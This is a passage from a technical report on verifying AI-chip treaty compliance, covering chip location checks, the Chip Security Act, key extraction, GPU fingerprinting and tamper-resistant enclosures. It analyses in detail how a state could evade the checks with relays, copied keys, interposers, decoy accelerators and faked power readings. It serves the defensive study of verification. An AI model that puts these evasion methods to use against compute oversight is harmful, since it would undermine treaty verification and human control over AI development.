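A landmark 50 km from site A would be on the evader's territory, where the evader's agents could reach it most easily. A falsely short time from this landmark would make the chip appear to be near site A. Landmarks hundreds of kilometres away that haven't been tampered with might not reveal the false reading, because their wide circles would include site A anyway. The verifier would therefore want at least two nearby landmarks controlled by different parties, perhaps in the embassies of other treaty members.

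A landmark could also be inside site A. Inspectors could seal a device there, check its position at each visit and have it time the accelerators over the data centre's network. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a similar scheme in which neighbouring systems regularly check that the others are still there, so an owner would have to move the whole group. If the evader moved 1,000 of site A's 10,000 accelerators, the remaining devices would measure an extra 8 milliseconds of delay to each one. Moving all 10,000 would pass the neighbours' checks, but the outside landmarks and the next inspection could reveal the move.

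The number of landmarks affects the cost. IAPS thinks a few dozen would be enough to show that chips are outside restricted countries, while AI Frontiers cites research that achieved good accuracy worldwide with fewer than 500. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* puts the cost of a landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus under $1 million to develop the firmware.

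### Chips the landmarks cannot see

Landmarks can measure delay only to chips that respond. The 1,000 unregistered accelerators originally hidden at site B would never contact the landmarks, so timing cannot reveal that site. However, it can reveal registered accelerators that the evader has moved there, which pairing does not detect.

A chip that stops responding may be broken, in storage, in transit or running in a hidden data centre. The verifier could set a deadline for it to respond again, but an evader might run the chip for a month at site B, 800 km from site A, and return it in time for its next test. If each chip must respond every hour at an unpredictable moment, there isn't enough time to move it between the sites by road.

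Delay measurements also don't show who is using a chip or for what. A user on another continent can rent an accelerator without moving it. Location checks therefore can't detect forbidden training at site A.

*5G CATS* (2026) notes that existing network-delay methods only report a location and leave others to act on it. It proposes a chip that checks location over the 5G mobile network and can also act against a device in the wrong place. Under a treaty, the evader might also control the mobile network.

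### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported on 3 December that Congress was still considering location requirements and might pass them in the defence bill.

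The Act does not require delay measurements. The draft would accept facility inspections, statements from the company or signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Statements from the company don't help if the company lies. An earlier text from the House Rules Committee would require exporters to report credible information that someone had faked a chip's location, but exporters can report only what they discover.

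An amendment dated 28 June 2026, also from the House Rules Committee, calls for the government to assess possible mechanisms, their costs and whether they would detect smuggling effectively. Independent attacks on working prototypes would be a sensible part of that assessment.

The Act would also not disable a chip found in the wrong place. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause under which the bill does not require kill switches or geofencing. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, plans a stricter bill next year that would require advanced processors to verify an operating licence.

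In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account.

The H100 prototype suggests that the association is probably wrong about feasibility if the goal is only to estimate a cooperative owner's location. The objection that the technology is untested is fairer when the owner cheats, because the prototype works over an ordinary connection but has not been tested against private fibre, copied keys or captured landmarks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* likewise calls location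 technologies potentially brittle and untested at scale.

Some supporters accept part of this criticism. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software-based checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they would still deter large smuggling projects, which would have to fake the locations of thousands of chips. That may be true of smugglers, but a state would spend most of its effort setting up the first link and finding a way to extract keys, so faking the thousandth location may take little extra work.

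### Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for monitoring data-centre GPUs. The requirement covers neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI computing. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool is meant to verify which chips customers have and where they are for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a figure that no outside party has checked, according to Voltgrid News.

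TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence relies on an open-source program, installed on the customer's servers, that collects data about the GPUs and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. According to the article, the tool works with three generations of GPU but offers cryptographic attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, not on the older Hopper. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool also uses communication delays to assess location.

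Publishing the program's code helps outsiders audit it, but the owner controls the server and could still run an altered copy. Attestation can show that a GPU is genuine, but *5G CATS* notes that Nvidia's attestation doesn't show where the GPU is. If the server sends the timed answer and the GPU provides the attestation separately, an evader could leave the server at site A and forward the attestation requests to site B, much as Chuang and colleagues used the attestation of a GPU in another computer. Requiring the GPU to use its key to produce the timed answer would stop this as long as the key stayed secret and the deadline was short enough.

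Nvidia has not explained how audits will verify location, when the requirement starts or which GPU models it covers. It also hasn't disclosed penalties for companies that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia will continue to inspect customer sites in person, which suggests it doesn't expect the software to be enough.

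An independent team could test the tool by moving a rack of GPUs to another city, leaving the reporting server behind and connecting the two by private fibre. If the tool still placed the GPUs at the original site, verifiers could not safely rely on it against a state.

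## Keeping module keys from being copied, and spotting copies

All the checks so far rely on a secret staying inside one device. If an evader copies module 4,217's private key to an ordinary computer, that computer can sign anything as that module. Rate limits and timing checks don't stop this, because the evader controls how often the computer signs and where it is.

### What a copied key is worth

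If accelerators accept any genuine module, one copied key can keep all 1,000 accelerators at site B running. With pairing, module 4,217's key works only with accelerator 4,217. The evader could move that accelerator to site B with one copy of the key and leave another copy at site A to send the verifier invented readings. As with a relay, no more than 10,000 accelerators can run in total, but no 8-millisecond delay reveals the move. Hiding 1,000 accelerators this way takes 1,000 copied keys.

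The manufacturer signs a certificate for each new module. An evader who steals the signing key can generate new module keys and certify them, creating modules that appear genuine but that no factory made. The verifier's registry would reject these modules if they reported, but a module at site B doesn't need to report. The accelerator therefore has to reject any module that lacks the verifier's own signature on the pair.

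| Secret the evader holds | What it allows at site B | Keys needed for 1,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| One module's key, without pairing | Authorising any accelerator | 1 |
| One module's key, with pairing | Authorising the accelerator in that pair | 1,000 |
| Manufacturer's signing key, if accelerators check only the manufacturer's certificate | Creating any number of modules | 1 |
| Manufacturer's signing key, if accelerators check the verifier's signature on the pair | Nothing by itself | – |
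| Verifier's signing key | Certifying any pair | 1 |

The verifier's signing key then becomes the most valuable secret in the system. Treaty members could split it so that, for example, five of seven governments must cooperate on each signature. The evader may be one of the seven, so the threshold must exceed the number of shares it and its allies hold.

### How a key gets out

**Side channels.** A chip's power use, timing and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it is processing. An attacker who records these variations while the chip signs can sometimes work out the key. Designers try to write signing code that behaves the same way whatever the key is. They can also make the module use its identity key less often. A module that signs with this key once a minute gives an attacker about 526,000 signatures a year to measure. Using it only once a day, to certify a temporary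 key that signs everything else, reduces that to 365.

An attacker can inject faults by disturbing the module with a voltage glitch or laser pulse while it signs. For some signature schemes, comparing a faulty signature with a correct one reveals the key. The module can check each signature before releasing it, but the attacker may then try to disturb the check.

An attacker can probe a chip by opening it and reading the key from its circuits. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Wayne Tee and Jonathan Happel, lists focused ion beams, which can cut and rebuild tiny structures, and laser scanning microscopes as tools that could extract the keys from Nvidia's GPUs. According to O'Gara and colleagues, ion beams and electron microscopes are getting cheaper, and chip makers need similar equipment to find faults in their own products. A state with a chip industry probably has suitable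 laboratories already. Small features and many layers of wiring make it harder to find a key, but also harder for inspectors to find a hidden backdoor. If the parties to a treaty chose a simple, older chip because it is easy to inspect, it would also be easier to probe.

If the factory generates the keys and loads them into the modules, an insider can copy them. Staff could also leak the key that signs the module's firmware, which would let an evader install software that reads out the private key. Petrie and Aarne propose that devices accept an update only if enough of the agreed parties have approved it.

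### What published attacks cost

In 2024, the hardware security laboratory NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on the YubiKey 5, a device for logging in to websites. The YubiKey stores its keys in an Infineon secure element, a chip designed to protect them. One step in Infineon's signing code took more or less time depending on secret values. After a few minutes of electromagnetic measurements close to the chip, NinjaLab could recover the signing key and make a working copy of the device.

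The flaw also affected Infineon's TPMs, the security chips found in many servers. Evaluators missed it for 14 years, in about 80 evaluations at the highest level of Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products. A designer who built a module around one of these certified chips would have followed good practice, yet owners could still have cloned the module.

NinjaLab stresses that the attack takes expensive equipment, custom software and technical skill. The researchers also needed a chip to practise on, and they worked out Infineon's method on the Feitian A22, a card with a similar chip that runs whatever program its holder loads. A treaty would give an evader comparable opportunities, since every member could take sample modules apart before installation.

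Finding an attack and repeating it can take very different amounts of effort, so smartcard evaluators rate the two separately. In the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), "identification" is the effort needed to demonstrate an attack, and "exploitation" is the effort needed to use it afterwards, for instance once someone has published a script. Kondziela (2025) describes in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* how a second laboratory, at the security company NCC Group, took on a request to duplicate EUCLEAK in late 2024.

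According to ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), European evaluators consider the time, expertise, equipment, inside knowledge and access that an attack needs, and whether the attacker has samples with known secrets. A party evading a treaty has an advantage on nearly all of these. It has 10,000 modules and years to work on them, and it needs no inside knowledge if the design is public.

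Nobody has published the cost of extracting a key from a verification module. Suppose that finding a working attack costs $5 million, and that each further key costs either $500 (a few minutes on a workbench) or $50,000 (several days in a chip laboratory). With paired modules, the totals are:

| | $500 per key | $50,000 per key |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the attack | $5 million | $5 million |
| 1,000 keys | $0.5 million | $50 million |
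| Total for site B | $5.5 million | $55 million |
| Total for 100,000 accelerators | $55 million | $5.005 billion |

If an accelerator costs $30,000, the hardware at site B is worth $30 million. The cheaper attack adds 18 per cent to that, while the more expensive one costs nearly twice as much as the accelerators. A state might pay for either if it considered the programme vital, but at the scale of the largest training runs only the cheaper attack is good value.

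The time it takes to copy each key also matters. At ten minutes a key, one technician could copy 1,000 keys in about four working weeks. At four days a key, copying the same number would take 20 laboratory benches 200 days, and the evader would have to keep all their staff quiet.

Without pairing, the evader needs only one key, and the expensive attack costs $5.05 million instead of $55 million. Designers should therefore aim for a high cost per key rather than assume nobody will find an attack. Petrie and Aarne expect that states can probably defeat the best current protections, but they find the cost per device hard to estimate. Papers on attacks help little because they mostly report equipment prices. The memory interposer in TEE.fail, for example, cost under $1,000, excluding the researchers' expertise and time.

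### Keeping the key inside the module

The module should generate its own private key and have no command that exports it. The factory then has no list of keys to leak, and an evader who breaks one module does not get the keys of any others.

Tamper-responsive storage makes each key harder to extract. The module keeps its key in memory that needs power to hold data, and erases the key if sensors connected to that memory detect an attack. Petrie and Aarne suggest sensors for radiation, lasers, voltage glitches, temperature and the rate of temperature change.

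Commercial devices already work this way. Petrie and Aarne count four products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government standard for devices that hold keys. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers did break an older IBM device. Little is known about how their sensors work, probably because makers of secure hardware often rely on secrecy, which a treaty module with a public design could not do.

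The sensors need power even when the module is in a crate or on a shelf, so the module needs a battery, and a flat battery erases the key just as an attack does. False alarms also help the evader hide failed attacks. If 1 per cent of site A's modules erased their keys by mistake each year, the verifier would expect about 100 reports annually. An evader whose attack succeeded nine times out of ten would ruin 111 modules while collecting 1,000 keys. If these failures were spread over two years, they would raise the number of reports by about half, and the verifier might blame a bad batch of sensors. The evader would also learn more about the sensors from each ruined module.

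Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that the verifier can investigate any device that misses one. An evader then could not take a module to a laboratory for four days unnoticed. The signal would help much less against an attack like EUCLEAK, because an interruption of a few minutes looks like a reboot.

### Physically unclonable functions

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, derives a secret from tiny manufacturing differences, so the chip doesn't have to store it. The common type uses SRAM, a kind of fast memory. When SRAM powers up, each cell settles at 0 or 1, and small imperfections give most cells a value that stays the same from one power-up to the next. The chip corrects the few cells that change and turns the pattern into a key. While the power is off, the key doesn't exist in a form that a microscope could read.

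A physical unclonable function (PUF) derives a key from tiny manufacturing imperfections in a chip. No factory can make a second chip with the same imperfections, but anyone who reads the key can copy it. The chip has to move the key through its wiring and hold it in registers to use it, and Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker could read it there with fine probes or a laser. Some PUFs can produce many different keys, so each one appears less often. That doesn't help with stored data, because the chip needs the same key every time it decrypts the same data.

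An SRAM PUF also does nothing to protect the rest of the chip. O'Gara and colleagues contrast it with a PUF built into the casing, which derives its secret from the casing's electrical properties. Drilling through the casing changes the measurements, so the module can no longer derive its key. This protection needs no battery while the power is off. Once the module is running and has its key in memory, the same circuit can detect intrusion and erase the key.

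According to Petrie and Aarne, deriving a key from a physical unclonable function (PUF) might take seconds, while active sensors respond in milliseconds, so a module should have both. They also warn against using a PUF key to protect something that many devices share, such as an accelerator's firmware. An evader who obtained that firmware once could unlock every device, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

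### Identifying a GPU by its imperfections

Manufacturing differences can also identify an accelerator whose key the evader has copied. Tee and Happel developed a software-only way to do this on ordinary GPUs.

A GPU contains many processing units called streaming multiprocessors. In the test, these units race to repeatedly add one to a shared counter. Each unit records the number it finds, which shows when its turn came. The order of turns differs from chip to chip, so the combined records serve as the GPU's fingerprint. The verifier supplies a random number, called a seed, that determines what takes part in the race and how long each participant waits. Different seeds produce different fingerprints, so an evader cannot answer a new challenge with an old recording.

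Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs from a cloud marketplace and ran the test ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the registered record and the other two as test runs. They identified each test run by finding the closest registered fingerprint.

| | Correct identifications | 95 per cent confidence interval |
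|---|---|---|
| One test run | 98.8% | 97.3–99.5% |
| Better match of two test runs | 100% | 98.5–100% |

The results are promising, but they come from 24 GPUs. If the verifier checked all 10,000 accelerators at site A every day and 1.2 per cent of checks went wrong, it would get 120 errors a day. Even with two runs, the confidence interval extends to 150 errors a day. A larger fleet also contains more GPUs that might resemble each other, and Tee and Happel expect they would need to record more fingerprints per GPU to stay as accurate.

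They also don't know how stable the fingerprints are. Temperature, transport, power cuts and ageing might all change them. This matters especially when the evader controls the cooling, because the evader could make a fingerprint drift and then blame the weather for the mismatch.

The most difficult requirement is that nobody can predict a fingerprint without the GPU, and Tee and Happel have not shown that their method meets it. The evader has the GPU and the published code, so they could collect almost 30,000 fingerprints a day and train a model to imitate the GPU. Tee and Happel propose several rounds in which independent teams attack the method, and say that inside knowledge of GPU design would help. They also suggest developing many different tests, so that an evader who has learned to imitate the GPU on one test would have to worry about others they have not seen.

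The verifier can recognise a fingerprint only if it has already recorded one for the same chip and seed, so any reserve tests would have to be registered before the chips left trusted hands, or by an inspector on site. At eight runs per seed, registering a fresh seed for every day of three years would take about seven hours on each GPU. The verifier would also have to keep the records secret, because an evader who obtained them could look up the answers.

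### Why a fingerprint cannot measure distance

Tee and Happel designed their method to replace keys in location checks. The response time in such a check includes both the signal's travel time and the 2.9-second run, so any uncertainty about the run time makes the distance uncertain too. An uncertainty of one per cent would be 29 milliseconds, long enough for a signal in optical fibre to travel 2,900 km and back.

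A relay to Site B, 800 km away, adds 8 milliseconds. An evader could hide this delay by raising the GPU's clock speed enough to run the test less than 0.3 per cent faster.

The verifier cannot solve this by timing a quick answer signed with the accelerator's key and then asking for the fingerprint separately. A computer with a copied key could give the quick answer at site A and pass the seed to the real GPU at site B, which would return its fingerprint a few milliseconds late.

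The fingerprint still makes a copied accelerator key less useful, because an evader who cannot imitate the GPU well must relay every challenge to the real one. The fingerprint could support a keyed timing test but is too weak to replace one. Swift (2024), who used similar timing differences to identify computer processors in *CPU-Auth*, likewise calls hardware fingerprints inherently less secure than dedicated key-storage chips, though cheaper and easier to deploy.

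### Counters and chains

Suppose the evader succeeds in copying a key. The verifier may still notice if the copy and the original both send it messages.

The simplest way to spot a copied key is a counter. W3C's *Web Authentication*, a standard for logging in to websites with devices such as YubiKeys, lets a device increase a counter each time it signs and include the count in the signed message. The website stores the last count. If module 4,217 had signed 5,000 messages when the evader copied its key, both devices would number their next message 5,001, and the verifier would receive the same number twice.

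W3C lists innocent causes for a repeated number, including a faulty device and messages that arrive out of order. The designer can rule out the ordering problem by allowing each verification module only one open challenge at a time. The module can also save each new number before it signs, so a power cut can make it skip a number but never repeat one. With both safeguards in place, two different messages with the same number and valid signatures are strong evidence of a copy. Any treaty member can check the messages without trusting the inspectorate.

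How a verifier responds to a counter mismatch matters as much as detecting it. In ImperialViolet's *Signature counters* (2023), Adam Langley argues that rejecting the message is pointless, because the attacker will raise the counter and try again. He wants the website to lock the account and investigate. The websites he had seen checking counters treated a mismatch as a temporary error, and he had never heard of a counter catching an attack. The chip verifier should suspend both devices and send an inspector, since the mismatch doesn't show which one is the copy.

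An evader can defeat a plain counter by alternating between the original and the copy and keeping their counts equal. After the copy answers on Monday with number 5,001, the evader has the original sign something unimportant. This moves the original's count to 5,001 too, so it can answer on Tuesday with 5,002.

A hash chain prevents this. A hash is a short number that a computer derives from a message and that changes if anything in the message changes. Each signed message includes the hash of the one before. On Tuesday, the original would include the hash of the unimportant message, which wouldn't match the hash of the message the verifier received on Monday. Extra requests can raise the original's count, but they can't make its hashes match the copy's.

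The landmarks can also reveal a copied key. If module 4,217 answers quickly to a landmark near site A and, ten minutes later, to one near site B, two devices are using its key.

### How an evader keeps a copy out of sight

On the web, the thief and the owner of a security key don't cooperate, and Langley notes that the thief can avoid a mismatch only by knowing exactly when the owner signs. Under a treaty, the evader has both devices and knows everything they sign.

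The evader can most easily avoid detection by never letting the copy at site B contact the verifier. The copy authorises accelerators over a short cable, while the verifier receives a single, consistent series of messages from site A. Counters and chains therefore don't reveal the copy, and the landmarks receive nothing from site B. If the verifier renews each module's authority every 30 days, the evader has to get each renewal to site B, which a courier with a memory stick could do once a month.

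More frequent renewals make synchronisation harder. If the accelerator demands the verifier's signature on a fresh random number every day, site B needs daily contact with site A, and an interruption of more than a day stops its work. Intelligence agencies would also have more traffic to find. If accelerators cannot pair with modules, the verifier can also count the requests made in module 4,217's name and sign only one a day, so a copied key would no longer serve 1,000 accelerators. But honest operators would also depend on daily contact with the verifier.

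With pairing, the evader also has to explain what is happening at site A. Accelerator 4,217 has gone to site B, and its module would report that it is missing. The evader has two ways to prevent this:

- **Silence the original.** A computer with the copied key sends the reports, and the original module stays switched off in its rack. This costs nothing until an inspector connects to the module and finds that its counter and chain stopped months ago. The evader would need a convincing replica with the copied key inside, and the replica would have to survive a physical examination.
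- **Keep the original working.** The evader puts an imitation of accelerator 4,217 beside the module, so that the module keeps signing a normal series of reports. The imitation needs the accelerator's key as well, which means breaking a second type of chip. Under the earlier assumptions, the evader would pay for two attacks and 2,000 keys, and the total for site B would rise to $11 million or $110 million.

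Keeping the original module working can also expose the evader, because accelerator 4,217 has been taking authorisations from a copy at site B. If the accelerator and the original module each record their exchanges, the two records no longer match, and an inspector who asked to see the real accelerator and compared them would find the difference. The evader might therefore report the accelerator as destroyed instead of bringing it back.

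### Withdrawing a copied key

Once the verifier discovers a copy, it can revoke the key. At site A, revocation takes effect as soon as the verifier stops accepting the module's reports. At site B, the copy keeps working until the module's current authority expires, which can take 30 days. The verifier should replace the key and the module together, because otherwise an evader with the old key could register a new key for its copy.

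Revoking one key is easy, but a flaw like the one NinjaLab found would put every module of that design in doubt. Revoking all their keys would stop site A's 10,000 accelerators, although the owner may have copied nothing. A software update would prevent new extractions but would not remove any copies already made. So inspectors would have to visit each module, confirm that it was genuine and watch it create a new key. A team that handled 100 modules a day would need 100 days for site A alone.

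O'Gara and colleagues propose using several designs, so that a successful attack works on only some of the chips. Part of site A could then continue during a recall. Using several designs would do less to protect against site B, because the evader needs only 1,000 keys. With two designs in equal numbers, a flaw in one would still expose 5,000 modules. Reducing that to fewer than 1,000 would take more than ten designs, and each would need its own review.

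They also expect regular replacement to interrupt attackers, since each new generation of accelerators should fix the known flaws. But new products can carry over flaws that nobody has reported. The flaw described in EUCLEAK survived for 14 years because Infineon used the same signing code in one product after another. A state that found such a flaw in a treaty module would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

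## Protecting what the module measures from a device placed in between

An evader who copies a module's key can forge its reports. An interposer can have the same effect without the key by feeding false readings to the genuine module, which then signs them. A relay passes on accurate readings from an accelerator somewhere else, whereas an interposer can falsify the readings of an accelerator that is in its proper rack.

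Timing doesn't expose an interposer on the cable between the module and the accelerator, because the interposer adds only a few nanoseconds of delay and can prepare harmless readings before the module requests them.

The attack suits an evader who wants to hide work at site A. Suppose the evader declares that all 10,000 accelerators are answering users' questions with a permitted model, but secretly trains a forbidden model on 1,000 of them, including accelerator 4,217. To hide the training, the evader needs that accelerator's module to keep reporting inference.

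### Three ways to feed a module false readings

A module in a spare expansion slot can read the accelerator's memory, which holds the model during training. The data travel over PCI Express, usually through switches and a processor that the owner controls. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker may be able to fake these reads. For example, an interposer, a device placed between the module and the slot, could return a recording of the memory made while the accelerator was running the permitted model.

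The module can't check the answers closely, because the PCI Express slot is slow compared with the accelerator's memory. An H100 moves about 3 terabytes a second to and from its memory, while PCI Express carries about 128 gigabytes a second. Reading all 80 gigabytes of memory through the slot takes over half a second, long enough for the accelerator to move that much data more than 20 times. Even an untampered reading therefore mixes data from many different moments.

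A decoy accelerator is more convincing than a recording because it does real work. The evader could use the neighbouring accelerator, 4,218, which is running the permitted model. The interposer sends module 4,217's memory reads to accelerator 4,218, and sends messages that need the pair's key to accelerator 4,217, which answers them correctly while it trains. The verifier can look for two modules that report the same memory contents, but the interposer could delay one set of readings by an hour.

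Power is easier to fake because a power sensor uses no key and measures whatever load is on its cable. The evader can run the cable with the sensor to a neighbouring accelerator and power accelerator 4,217 through another cable. A programmable load that replays a recorded current would also work, and would be much more convincing than the electric heater mentioned earlier.

### How much an untouched power sensor reveals

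If the power reading is false, the verifier loses a way to detect hidden training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. A statistical model learned the patterns of the permitted work and flagged any five-second stretch that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the stretches that contained hidden training. It also detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, typically within 3 seconds.

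The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, site A's 10,000 accelerators would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, although a rate estimated from one alarm is uncertain. The test was also limited to one GPU and a small model of 168 million parameters.

An evader can attack this check without touching the probe, by running some training while the verifier records the permitted work. Kimpson added 18 stretches of training, 90 seconds in all, to the 340 stretches that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed every stretch of a run in which training shared the GPU with inference, and it raised fewer alarms on permitted work. It still flagged over 99 per cent of ordinary training, so testing it on ordinary training would not have revealed the problem.

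Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, studied how much hidden computing could fit within a given energy reading. On an Nvidia A100, the energy for one operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, mostly depending on the number format. An owner can therefore do the declared work with low-energy operations and use the energy saved for hidden work, and the total still looks like that of an honest but inefficient run.

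In the researchers' worst case, the declared work keeps the chip busy for 42 per cent of the time, and hidden work fills the other 58 per cent in a compact format that runs twice as many operations a second. Measured in the declared format, the hidden work comes to 2 × 0.58 = 1.16 times the chip's capacity over the whole period. This assumes that the evader gets every advantage at once. A schedule that the researchers constructed hid at least 0.41 times the chip's capacity. If the verifier can also repeat the declared work under the same conditions, the bound falls to 0.059 in the most restricted case, which still allows up to 590 accelerators' worth of hidden work across site A.

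The two studies differ because Kimpson used the current's pattern over time, while Kimpson and colleagues used only the total energy. Both assume the evader cannot touch the meter, so neither result holds if the cable goes to the wrong load.

### Why a per-pair key does not make readings true

A per-pair key stops an interposer from changing messages that the accelerator has tagged, but the owner may be able to change the contents before the accelerator adds the tag. For example, if software on the server supplies a count of operations, the owner can edit that software so that the accelerator tags a false count.

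Firmware signed by the manufacturer could itself read the counter and tag the result. The verifier would then have to trust the chip maker again, and a count shows how much the chip computed but not for what purpose. Kimpson and colleagues note that such readings need tamper-resistant paths and attested monitoring firmware, neither of which exists yet.

### Putting the module on the only data path

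Petrie and Aarne suggest putting the module on the main data path, where the accelerator cannot work without it. They call such a component an interlock. If all data and instructions reach the accelerator through the interlock, an evader who sends the interlock a harmless set can't send the accelerator a different one. If the evader put a decoy behind the interlock to do the permitted work, accelerator 4,217 would have no data to train on.

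The interlock could be part of the network card. Amazon already fits its own network cards in Nvidia's 72-accelerator NVL72 racks, and its Nitro system uses network cards as a security boundary. However, Petrie and Aarne expect that large cloud companies would find it costly to replace their own network hardware and protocols. The card would also need upgrading as networks get faster.

Nvidia's accelerators can also exchange data directly over NVLink, which carries about 900 gigabytes a second on an H100, compared with about 100 for a modern network card. Eight H100s in one server, or 72 newer accelerators in one rack, could train a model together without exchanging data through a network card. The card would carry only the training data coming in and the finished model going out, and the owner could move both on a storage drive instead.

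Encrypting more paths adds more overhead. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all traffic over PCI Express would take the equivalent of 0.5 per cent of an H100's computing power, compared with 3 per cent for NVLink and 11 per cent for the accelerator's memory.

An interlock can also add up the computation used to train a model. In this design, each transfer between accelerators carries a list of how many operations every contributing accelerator has done. An evader could reset the count by saving a half-trained model and reloading it as outside data. To slow such evasion, the interlock could refuse unexplained data until an auditor confirmed seeing its hash three months earlier. If each session were capped at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a run of 10<sup>27</sup> would take about 30 months.

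The evader could still give accelerator 4,217 an ordinary network card and leave the interlock attached to a decoy. To prevent this, either the accelerator must refuse data that its own interlock hasn't encrypted, which requires new firmware, or a casing must hold the accelerator and interlock together.

### Sealing the module and accelerator together

An enclosure around the module, the accelerator and the cables between them prevents anyone from attaching an interposer without opening it. If the module only reports, erasing its keys when someone opens the enclosure is enough, because the reports stop. If it also authorises, Petrie and Aarne want the enclosure to disable the accelerator permanently, so that the evader can't give up the module and keep the chip. For existing hardware, they suggest capacitors that would damage the chip with excess voltage. At the 1 per cent yearly false-alarm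 rate assumed earlier, site A would destroy about 100 good accelerators a year, worth $3 million in total.

Cooling is difficult because accelerators produce up to 1,200 watts of heat each. A casing between the chip and its cooling plate has to be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger casing has to let air or liquid through, and each opening is a possible way in. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal foam that leaves no straight path inside, and using radio signals to detect changes in the foam's shape. Tests of the radio technique they cite used only metallic probes. For liquid cooling, a sealed loop could pass its heat to outside water at the wall of the enclosure.

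Large enclosures are easier to build but harder to maintain. At the working figure of 810 failures a year among 10,000 accelerators, about half of eight-accelerator enclosures would contain a failed accelerator within a year, while an enclosure around a 72-accelerator rack would have about six failures. Spare accelerators inside the enclosure could replace the failed ones. Petrie and Aarne think this would be easier in a rack where every accelerator connects through central switches than in a grid like Google's, where one failed chip disrupts the routing.

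Retrofitted enclosures are also installed after the chips leave the factory, so the verifier has to guard against tampering before installation. The enclosures of today's key-storage devices would need adapting to an accelerator's shape and heat, and Petrie and Aarne doubt that even those enclosures would stop a state attacker.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya also doubts that any casing will soon give full assurance against a highly capable attacker, and relies on cameras, sensors or guards as well. There is still little evidence from 2026 on enclosures for accelerators. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) mentions TamperSec, a project to secure AI hardware against physical tampering, but gives no test results.

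### Comparing measurements and repeating the work

The evader has to keep every false reading consistent with the others. Suppose programmable loads imitate inference for the 1,000 hidden accelerators, and each draws 700 watts, as an H100 can. Site A then uses 0.7 megawatts more than its modules report, out of a total of about 10 megawatts. A verifier's meter on the site's incoming supply would show this 7 per cent excess, unless the evader could imitate the current without drawing the power.

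Comparing measurements adds protection only if the evader needs a separate attack for each one. A decoy accelerator's power, memory and traffic readings agree because they are all real readings of the decoy. To expose a decoy, the verifier needs a measurement that includes the hidden accelerator, such as the site's total power.

The module could also check the declared work by recomputing a random part of it. The owner declares each operation, such as multiplying two large blocks of numbers, and the module compares its own results with the declared ones. Petrie and Aarne calculate that checking one of the 192 processing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip takes roughly 1/192 of the chip's computing power. If 1 per cent of the declared results were false, 459 random checks would find at least one with 99 per cent probability. The declarations need about 10 kilobytes a second for each accelerator,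 or 8.6 terabytes a day for site A.

Recomputation shows that the declared work happened, but not that it was the only work done. A decoy passes because it did the declared work. Accelerator 4,217 could also finish its declared inference quickly and train in the time left over, so a limit on total computing, such as the power bound, is a useful addition.

| Remedy | What it prevents | Rough cost | What remains |
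|---|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Showing the module different data from the accelerator's | 0.5 to 11 per cent of computing power for encryption, plus new hardware | Other data paths, and a swapped network card |
| Shared enclosure | Attaching an interposer unnoticed | Cooling changes, spares and false alarms | A state that can defeat the casing |
| Comparing measurements | Faking a single reading | Extra sensors | A decoy, unless a measurement includes the hidden accelerator |
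| Recomputing samples | Declaring work that never ran | About 1/192 of a chip to check one processing unit | Extra hidden work |

An enclosure keeps the interlock attached to the right accelerator, and the interlock protects the data that must still pass through the enclosure's wall.

### Tapping the cluster instead of the chip

Researchers proposed a different approach in 2026 that does not bind a module to each accelerator. The verifier treats the whole cluster as a sealed box and records everything that enters or leaves it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues call their version a Secure Gateway Device. It works like this:

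1. The owner isolates the cluster, so that the only links to the outside pass through the verifier's network taps, devices that copy traffic.
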